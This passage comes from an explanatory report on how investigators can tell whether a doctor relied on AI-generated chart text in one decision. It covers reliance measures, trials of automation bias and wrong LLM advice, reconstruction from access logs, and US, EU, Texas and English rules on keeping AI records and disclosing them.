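In the invented case, the hardest thing to establish is what the emergency doctor would have done without the AI summary. Experiments can measure how often AI output changes decisions across many doctors and patients, but an investigator examining one past decision has to rely on circumstantial evidence.

### Why seeing an output is not the same as relying on it

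A doctor who agrees with an AI output may have reached the same view before seeing it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an LLM tool that cites guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own. A log would show 736 exposures to AI advice, but the published counts imply that in 473 of them (64%), the physician had already chosen the correct answer and CORA then gave the same one.

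Other evidence may also have been enough to lead to the same decision. If the chart had contained a cardiologist's letter diagnosing atrial fibrillation from an ECG, the emergency doctor might have started the drug because of the letter alone.

Repeated statements complicate this test. Without the September summary, the emergency doctor might have opened the June discharge summary and found the same false diagnosis. In that case, the decision would still have depended on AI output, because an AI tool wrote the June summary too. The investigator should therefore ask what the doctor would have done without any statement derived from the March note.

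An AI tool can also influence a decision by not raising an alarm. If a patient's deterioration score stays low, a doctor may skip a blood test they would otherwise have ordered, and the investigator then has no order to examine and no wording to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a form of automation bias and notes that, in aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that older automated systems failed to flag.

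### Recording a judgement before the output appears

The most direct test is to ask for the doctor's judgement before showing the AI output and again afterwards. For a choice between fixed options, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a simple measure of how often people change their minds:

switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI / decisions in which the person and the AI first disagreed

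For a numerical estimate, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of atrial fibrillation at 20%, an AI tool estimates 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75, so the doctor moved three quarters of the way towards the tool's estimate. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

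*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) used this measure with 283 palliative care clinicians, who estimated whether patients with advanced cancer would live another two weeks. All the clinicians received the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from another clinician. The average weight given to the advice was 0.44 in the algorithm group and 0.31 in the other group.

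The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so Bruun and colleagues had to exclude those cases. It can also give strange results when the two are close, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. A doctor who moves from 58% to 64% after advice of 60% gets a weight of 3, although the change is small.

Averages can mislead too. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, the typical mean in studies of advice is 0.3, but such a mean can hide a mixture of strategies. Everyone might have moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or three people in ten might have adopted it completely while the rest ignored it. In the second case, those three people's decisions depended entirely on the advice.

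A changed estimate doesn't necessarily change the decision. Moving from 20% to 50% changes it if the doctor would treat at 40%, but not if the doctor would wait for 70%.

These measures count any movement towards the AI, whether or not the AI was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate justified from unjustified reliance with two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
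- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. Schemmer and colleagues tested the rates on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Such participants are typical of this research, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices. Chanda and colleagues applied the same rates to physicians, and also asked them whether CORA's citations supported its answer:

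| Outcome | All cases | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, adopted CORA's right answer | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right at first, resisted CORA's wrong answer | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

CORA helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a wrong answer from CORA seemed to have a supporting citation, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

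A more basic problem with before-and-after designs is that people sometimes change their minds just because they think again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from CORA's effect. Thinking again seems to have corrected few errors by itself, since the physician never ended up with the right answer in the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong. But those questions may have been harder, and CORA's wrong answer may have reinforced the physician's. The counts also imply that physicians abandoned a correct answer six times even though CORA had just agreed with it.

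The problem can be worse when doctors see whole cases twice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, first without an LLM and then with one. A control group that reconsidered its answers without AI would show how much of the change came from the second attempt.

Chart summaries are especially hard to test this way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction before they consult the AI. Before opening the chart, the emergency doctor could form a view of the patient's dizziness but couldn't guess her past diagnoses. A more useful test would compare doctors who receive the summary with doctors who receive only the underlying documents.

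### Withholding the output at random

In a randomised comparison, software shows the AI output for some patients and hides it for others. Suppose that doctors prescribe an anticoagulant to 30% of patients when they see the output and 20% when they don't. For every 100 patients, the output then leads to 10 more treatments overall. At least 10 of the 30 treatments given with the output, or one third, would not have happened without it:

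minimum share = (30 − 20) / 30 = 1/3

This is a minimum because the output may also have discouraged some treatments. The table shows the two extremes for 100 patients. Both extremes fit the observed rates of 30% and 20%.

| What the doctor would do for the patient | Output never discourages treatment | Output discourages as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Treat with or without the output | 20 | 0 |
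| Treat only with the output | 10 | 30 |
| Treat only without the output | 0 | 20 |
| Not treat in either case | 70 | 50 |

At the first extreme, 10 of the 30 treatments depended on the output, and at the second, all 30 did. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because nobody can observe the same doctor treating the same patient both with and without the output.

The same calculation works for inaction. If doctors order no blood test for 40% of patients when they can see a risk score and for 30% when they can't, at least a quarter of the decisions not to test when the score was visible depended on it. Random withholding can therefore measure an AI tool's influence on decisions not to act, which leave little evidence in any one chart.

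In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six invented patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician saw AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. Physicians who received a single recommended treatment chose the AI's plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. By the formula above, at least 70% of the choices that matched the AI's plan depended on the advice, before allowing for sampling error.

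The result holds only if the AI output is assigned at random. If doctors could open the tool whenever they wanted, they might open it mainly for patients they already meant to treat.

The groups also have to stay separate. A doctor in the group without the summary might find the same diagnosis in an older AI-written note, and the experiment would then underestimate the total influence of AI output. Patients can also bring AI advice into the consultation. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital, in which patients were randomly given access to a chatbot before their appointments. Clinical decisions shifted in the direction of the chatbot's advice, even though the physicians had not consulted it.

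Another assumption is that advice about one patient doesn't affect decisions about the next. A doctor who learns a rule from the tool may apply it to later patients, even when the software hides the output. The trial in China addressed a related problem by also randomising physicians, so that some never saw a patient with chatbot access. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

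The samples also have to be large. With 100 patients in each group, a difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 22, so the output may have had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the interval is about 6 to 14.

Even a perfect experiment can show that at least 10 of the 30 treatments depended on AI, but not which ones. An investigator can learn more about a particular case by looking at similar patients. Suppose doctors gave an anticoagulant to 9% of dizzy patients with a normal ECG when a summary listed atrial fibrillation, and to 1% when the software hid the summary. Then at least eight in nine of the treatments given with the summary visible depended on it. This would be strong evidence about the group, but the emergency doctor might still have had an unusual reason for prescribing the drug.

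Hospitals can't ethically withhold a tool that clearly prevents harm, so random withholding is easier to justify while a hospital is introducing a tool whose benefit is uncertain. To support later investigations, the hospital would also have to log the patients whose doctors did not receive the output. The Bern pilot did not log them.

### Trials in which doctors received wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested directly for automation bias in *Trust or Verify?* by planting errors in an LLM's advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary resources. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

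*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received correct advice with physicians whose advice contained errors. Reviewers who did not know which advice the physicians had received gave their diagnostic reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the group with correct advice and 73.3% in the group with errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% of cases with errors.

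These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Both groups received correct advice on three cases, so if the errors affected only the other three, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice.

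However, the trial had no group without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. This difference is good evidence that the content of the advice changed the physicians' diagnoses, but it can't show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

A follow-up trial tested whether warnings help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average judgement of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations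 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Doctors may therefore rely on the same text to different degrees depending on the signals shown with it. An investigator would need to know what colour the light was, which a log of only the recommendation would not show.

Sivaraman and colleagues used an AI system's own mistakes instead of planting errors, and their results are more encouraging. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments in advance. Always following the AI's recommendations would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendations chose optimally in 56.3% of decisions and unaided physicians in 47.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

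When the AI's recommendation was poor, the physicians often improved on it by choosing a nearby plan, for example one with slightly less fluid. They chose such a plan in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, although this increase could be due to chance. Seven participants in the whole experiment wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case. This kind of influence is easy to miss because the final decision doesn't match the AI's recommendation.

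The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, while Sivaraman and colleagues compared imperfect advice with none. The sepsis physicians also moved towards the AI's exact plan about as often when it was poor as when it was good, which suggests that they did not always recognise bad advice. Many of them adjusted the plan, which kept their decisions from getting worse overall.

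Experiments from before LLMs were common, mostly in imaging, found the same vulnerability. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers held up better, though their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

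*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites older evidence that incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. It also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI recommendations.

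Together, these trials make it plausible that a wrong line in a summary could mislead an experienced doctor. But their participants knew they were receiving advice, and most worked on written cases rather than with real patients. The emergency doctor read the false diagnosis as a fact from the chart, which may be more persuasive than a recommendation.

### Reconstructing one decision

An investigator of a single case can't repeat the decision without the AI output, but can compare four kinds of evidence: the timing, the wording of the order, the sources the doctor opened and the doctor's recollection. Suppose the full log for the invented case shows that the emergency doctor first opened the AI summary at 15:10, opened it again at 15:21:20 and ordered the anticoagulant 40 seconds later. The log shows no ECG opened under the doctor's login. The reason on the order form is "history of atrial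 fibrillation", and the doctor later recalls seeing the diagnosis in the summary.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary opened 40 seconds before the order | The doctor had the diagnosis in view when ordering | The doctor had already decided and was checking the medication list |
| Same phrase in the summary and on the order form | The doctor took the diagnosis from the summary | Doctors use this phrase all the time |
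| No ECG opened | The doctor did not check the diagnosis against an ECG in the EHR | The doctor looked at a paper tracing |
| The doctor recalls seeing the diagnosis in the summary | The summary was the source | The doctor inferred this later, after learning of the error |

The 40 seconds are suggestive because doctors often look up a fact just before acting on it. But in the twelve minutes after first opening the summary, the doctor could also have examined the patient, phoned a colleague or settled on a treatment. A short interval is better evidence when the log shows nothing else in between and the doctor had not seen the document before.

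Matching wording is most useful as evidence of copying when it is distinctive. Almost anyone could write "history of atrial fibrillation" without reading the AI summary. If the summary had invented a diagnosis date of 2019 and the doctor's note repeated it, copying would be much more likely, because the doctor would be unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

The absence of an AI output's wording from a physician's notes is weak evidence that the output didn't influence the decision. In the trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had received an LLM's report before the consultation from notes by those who hadn't. The paper interprets this as strong evidence that physicians didn't directly adopt the LLM's text. It is reasonable evidence against widespread copying, but the reports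 could still have changed a few decisions without making the notes as a whole look different.

The missing ECG entry in the log is evidence that the emergency doctor did not look for an earlier ECG showing the condition. It doesn't show that the doctor ignored ECGs altogether, because the doctor already knew of a normal one, perhaps from a tracing printed at the bedside.

The doctor's account can fill some of these gaps, but people don't always know what influenced them. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* cites a study in which experienced general practitioners said they ignored an algorithm's advice when it conflicted with their own judgement, but the study did not measure whether they did. After a serious bleed, a doctor may blame the summary to reduce personal responsibility, or play down its role to avoid admitting that nobody checked it.

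The investigator should interview the doctor early and start with an open question, such as "How did you know that she had atrial fibrillation?" If the investigator shows the doctor the log first, the doctor may build an explanation around it. The investigator should ask last what the doctor would have done without the summary, because that answer is the most speculative.

Some rival explanations would change the investigator's conclusion about the September summary but not about AI output in general:

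- **The June discharge summary:** the access log would probably show whether the doctor opened it. An AI tool wrote it, so the decision would still depend on AI output.
- **The patient:** she may have told the doctor that she had atrial fibrillation after reading it in her June discharge summary. Her statement would sound independent but derive from the same AI error.
- **A colleague:** a specialist may have recommended the drug by phone. The investigator would have to ask where the specialist got the diagnosis.
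- **A new observation:** a bedside monitor may have shown an irregular rhythm that afternoon. If the doctor would have prescribed the drug on that basis alone, the decision did not depend on the AI's diagnosis.

Only the last of these, or a colleague with independent evidence, would seriously weaken the case that the decision relied on AI output. The investigator should check the monitor's stored data, if the hospital kept them, and ask the nurses who were present.

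A small experiment can help with the remaining uncertainty. The investigator could give the case to emergency doctors who don't know its outcome, after removing every mention of the atrial fibrillation diagnosis from a random half of the copies. If 15 of the 20 doctors shown the diagnosis prescribed the drug, compared with 1 of the 20 not shown it, at least 93% of the prescriptions in the first group would depend on the diagnosis, though sampling error makes this figure imprecise in such a small test.

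This approach works best when doctors agree on what to do without the AI output. Unaided physicians in the sepsis experiment chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, so a panel of colleagues could say little about what any one physician would have done. Starting an anticoagulant for dizziness in a patient with a normal ECG and no history of atrial fibrillation would be much more unusual.

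If the investigator found no sign of an irregular rhythm or any other independent source, reliance on the AI output would be by far the best explanation for the order. That would still be an inference, and whether it is strong enough to establish liability is a legal question.

### Attestations and routine recording

A hospital might make reconstruction easier by asking doctors to tick "I used AI" when they sign a note or place an order. The box is easy to add and can reveal the use of tools outside the EHR, such as a chatbot on a personal phone. But it doesn't show whether doctors relied on the AI, and it is accurate only if they know when they have used it. The emergency doctor might honestly leave it blank after reading the June discharge summary, which looks like any other hospital document. In a clinic where a scribe drafts every note, the box, like the AIAST label, would apply to all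 of them and so couldn't help tell them apart.

A more useful question would be "What is this diagnosis based on, and what did you check?" If the emergency doctor had answered "AI summary, not checked", the investigator would have direct evidence recorded before the bleed. Writing the answer might also have prompted the doctor to ask the patient. But answering takes effort, and a doctor who has to do it for every order will soon start reusing a standard phrase.

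Asking doctors for a judgement before and after they see the AI output gives better evidence of its influence but takes longer. Chanda and colleagues expected their 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or 75 to 113 seconds each, including reading the question and rating the citations. At 75 seconds per decision, a doctor who made 40 decisions in a shift would spend 50 minutes on this. The doctor would have spent some of that time thinking about the decisions anyway, but few emergency departments could spare the rest.

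Recording also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. One physician in the sepsis experiment spent more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The physician was describing the AI's advice, but a compulsory form could easily have a similar effect. Requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer also prevents them from adopting that answer without forming their own view, the kind of reliance that most worries investigators. Measurements from such a system might therefore underestimate reliance in ordinary practice.

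This side effect could be good for patients. In a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians and an AI assessed cases independently before the AI wrote a synthesis of both assessments. *AI Consilium* reports that diagnostic performance was better than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Asking doctors for their own judgement first therefore does not seem to remove the benefit of AI advice, although it could lead some doctors to defend a wrong first answer.

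The burden of recording a prior judgement is easier to justify for a random sample of high-risk decisions than for every order. If the emergency department asked doctors for one on 1 in 20 new anticoagulant prescriptions, it could estimate how often AI output leads them to start the drug, but it would probably have no such record for the patient who bled.

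## Legal duties to record, keep and disclose

How much of the September decision anyone can reconstruct depends partly on which records the law makes hospitals and vendors keep. Most laws on clinical AI regulate products or computer systems. They create some of the evidence an investigator needs, but they seldom require anyone to record whether a particular doctor checked a particular statement. This table shows the position in early December 2026:

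| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US device exclusion for decision support | Design and intended use of software | In force |
| HIPAA audit controls | Activity in systems with patient data | In force |
| US "source attributes" | Descriptions of decision-support tools | End on 28 December 2026 |
| Texas S.B. 1188 | Review of AI-created records | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Logs of high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
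| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| NHS England scribe guidance | Adoption and use of AI scribes | Guidance, not legislation |

### The US test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless an exclusion applies. Congress created one for decision-support software in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains its four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

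1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as the waveform of an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

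The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to do, not whether a doctor verifies its output or relies on it. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the tool's inputs, describing in plain language how they built and validated the tool, and showing the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. A doctor can follow the advice of a tool that meets the criterion without reading any of this information, or carefully check every output of a tool that fails it. The legal status of the September summary tool is therefore not evidence of what the emergency doctor did.

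In an FDA example close to the invented case, software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a portable heart monitor's report and lists treatments in order of priority meets the third criterion. If the diagnosis came from a scribe's mistake instead, the software could follow the treatment guidelines exactly for a patient who doesn't have the disease.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. It also cites automation bias, which includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke can be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours cannot.

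The FDA's 2026 guidance moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still does not explain which decisions count as time-critical, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. It is therefore unclear whether the limit applies to a tool that summarizes charts for emergency departments, since doctors may use it for both a suspected stroke and mild dizziness.

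The FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules against tools that give a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the tools meet the other criteria. This guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It is not binding, although the four criteria are law.

### Audit logs under HIPAA

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals and practices to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. Vendors that handle this data for them have the same duty, including most companies that supply AI scribes to hospitals. The duty generally doesn't cover a public chatbot that a doctor uses through a personal account.

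HIPAA's audit-control standard is one sentence long and does not mention AI. A log entry showing that Dr B opened a summary at 15:10 could satisfy it, even if the log omitted the prompt, the model version and the text of the summary. HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, such as their security policies and records of required reviews. It does not expressly set that period for raw system logs, so the safest retention period for a hospital is longer than the minimum a court might accept.

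The US health department proposed more detailed security rules in January 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has since moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it under "long term actions".

From July 2027, a separate HIPAA rule published in November 2026 will give hospitals 15 days instead of 30 to respond when patients request their charts, with one possible extension. But National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* explains that the right of access covers the "designated record set", which is narrower than the full EHR. The set includes records that an organisation uses to make decisions about patients. A signed note clearly belongs in it and an access log probably doesn't, but a transcript that a doctor used only to check a draft could be argued either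 way.

### The end of the federal transparency rules

The US government also certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

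Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes predictive tools have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, such as its developer, intended use, training data, validation and known risks. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the disclosure duty applies to tools supplied as part of certified software, so a practice that bought its AI scribe separately might never have received this information.

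The proposal to remove the source attributes and risk-management duties is now final. ONC, the federal office previously called ASTP, published the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October. Both duties end when it takes effect on 28 December.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. This is a strong objection, because low use at the bedside is weak evidence of whether those teams needed the information.

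Without the source attributes, an investigator loses some useful information. The attributes describe a tool in general, so they might show that its developer had never tested it on emergency patients, but not what the tool wrote about one patient in September. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand it again with every model update.

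ONC kept two requirements that matter more for reconstructing a decision. The first is the set of privacy and security criteria, which include tamper-resistant audit logs. ONC had proposed removing these criteria but retained them, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The second is that certified software must still let users give feedback on "evidence-based" interventions, such as alerts built on clinical guidelines. The exported feedback must include the intervention, the action taken, the user and the date. This is close to the record an investigator would want, but the requirement does not cover AI models' predictions.

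### Duties to review AI-made records

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* has regulated practitioners' use of AI for diagnostic purposes since 1 September 2025. Practitioners may use AI this way, including for recommendations based on a patient's record, if they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients about this use.

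An earlier version of the Texas bill would have required a review "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed". A House amendment replaced this with the reference to the board's standards. A doctor who reviewed a note and missed an error might have broken the law under the earlier wording, but probably has not under the final wording if the doctor followed the board's standards.

It is uncertain how the law would apply to the invented case. The March doctor used AI to write a note, which is not obviously a diagnostic purpose. The emergency doctor's use of an AI summary to choose a treatment fits the description better, but it is unclear whether "all records" would include a discharge summary that another hospital's tool wrote in June. The section also does not require doctors to record what they checked an AI-created record against, so a signature could be the only evidence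 that they reviewed it.

The Texas attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. Licensing bodies can act against practitioners who violate the law three or more times. The Act does not mention lawsuits by patients, although a patient's lawyer might cite a violation as evidence of poor care.

The duty to tell patients may indirectly help investigators, because a patient who knows that a doctor used AI can ask for its records. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from TMLT, an insurer of Texas doctors, describes a second state law, House Bill 149, that also requires providers to inform patients about AI.

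Ontario's doctors must also review AI-generated notes, but they don't have to confirm in the AI scribe that they have done so. The province's auditor general pointed out this gap in an audit, according to an article on Mondaq. All 20 scribes approved by the provincial procurement agency made at least one error in testing, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Compulsory confirmation would record who reviewed each note and when, but it would have the same weakness as a signature unless it also identified the source the doctor used.

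### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties, but they do not yet apply to clinical systems. They cover "high-risk" AI, which includes two main groups in healthcare:

- **Medical devices:** AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an independent body. This covers most software that EU device law treats as informing diagnosis or treatment. The duties begin on 2 August 2028.
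- **Emergency triage:** AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The duties begin on 2 December 2027.

A postponement in 2026 set both dates. A scribe that only documents a visit may fall into neither group, and whether a chart summariser falls into one depends on what its developer intends it for. The logging duties could therefore apply to none of the three tools in the invented case.

High-risk systems will have to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and oversee its operation. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

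Six months is a short time to keep logs when an error can spread through a chart. A hospital could lawfully delete a log from March in September, around the time of the bleed. It could argue that a suitable period for clinical AI is much longer, but the Act does not specify one.

The Act does not list what a clinical log must contain either, though it does for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Logs for those systems must include the time of each use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. If clinical AI logs had to include similar details, investigators could answer several of their questions.

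The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard an output. Like the FDA's fourth criterion, this requirement makes it possible for people to check outputs but does not prove that they did.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to obtain evidence from a vendor. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

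Suppose the invented case happened in the EU and the practice used a scribe first sold in 2027. The patient could show the court that the March note contained a diagnosis unsupported by any ECG and that she had only asked a question. If this made her claim plausible, the court could order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, but only what was necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected.

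The court would presume that the scribe was defective if the vendor failed to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court would also presume that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. A bleed after a false diagnosis might not count as typical, because two more AI tools and the emergency doctor came between the note and the drug.

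A further rule could help if the technology was too complex for the patient to explain. When a claimant faces excessive difficulties proving their case despite disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows them to be likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

Deleted logs would be a harder problem, because a vendor only has to disclose evidence at its disposal. It could argue that logs deleted on an ordinary schedule do not trigger the first presumption. But claimants can generally sue up to ten years after the product was placed on the market, and up to 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. A vendor that keeps logs for six months may therefore lose evidence it needs to rebut a presumption years later.

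The directive also limits the vendor's most obvious defence, that a doctor should have caught the mistake. If a defective product and a third party's conduct both caused the damage, the third party's conduct does not reduce the vendor's liability to the patient. A doctor's signature may still matter to whether the scribe was defective, since a vendor can design a product on the assumption that someone will review its drafts.

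However, the directive covers defective products, so it doesn't make it easier to prove that a doctor was negligent in failing to check AI output. National law governs negligence claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### England's guidance on scribes

England relies more on assurance before adoption. NHS England issued its guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Atiku describes how suppliers prepare safety evidence under the DCB0129 standard, while the organisation using the product prepares its own safety documents under DCB0160. These include hazard logs, which list the ways a product could harm patients and the measures that reduce each risk.

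A hazard log might list "scribe records a patient's question as a diagnosis" as a risk, with clinician review as the safeguard. The log would be useful in a claim against the practice because it would show that the practice knew of the danger, but it would have no entry for the March visit. The guidance's preference for deleting audio and transcripts after verification also means the practice could follow the guidance carefully and have nothing left to show what the patient said.

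### Following a negligence claim

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. In both the United States and England, the usual standard is that each of these is more likely than not. The evidence she needs depends on whom she sues:

| Defendant | Possible fault | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March doctor | Signed a false diagnosis | Recording, transcript, AI draft |
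| June hospital | Repeated it without support | Tool's inputs, reviewer's edits |
| Emergency doctor | Started a drug without confirming the diagnosis | Access log, order, record of questions to the patient |
| Scribe vendor | Supplied a faulty product | Model version, prompt, earlier complaints |

The claim against the emergency doctor does not require proof that AI wrote the diagnosis. If a careful doctor would have confirmed the diagnosis before prescribing, failing to confirm it is a breach, whether a model or a colleague made the mistake. Its source could still affect what counts as careful, since a visible warning that the text was unverified AI output would make accepting it harder to defend.

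Legal causation also differs from reliance on AI, because a court asks what would have happened if the doctor had taken proper care. Suppose the emergency doctor should have asked the patient about the diagnosis, but the patient had read her June discharge summary and would have confirmed it. Asking would not have prevented the prescription, so the claim could fail even though the doctor relied on AI output, unless proper care required a further check. The patient also has to prove that the drug caused the bleed.

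#### What the patient can demand

In US federal courts, each side can obtain relevant, non-privileged information, including electronic data, if the request is proportionate. A subpoena can compel a vendor outside the case to produce it. State courts, which hear most malpractice claims, have broadly similar rules. English courts can also order disclosure from people outside the case, and sometimes before it begins.

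A lawyer who asks for "the complete medical record" may receive little more than the signed notes. A better request would go to both the hospital and the vendor and name the access logs, note versions, AI drafts, prompts, retrieved documents, model versions and retention settings. Some material may still be unavailable. For example, US law protects certain internal safety analyses from disclosure, although a hospital can't protect an original chart or log by adding it to a safety file.

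In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles people to know when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, but generally not which employees did so. A patient might therefore learn that someone opened her summary at 15:10, but not that it was Dr B.

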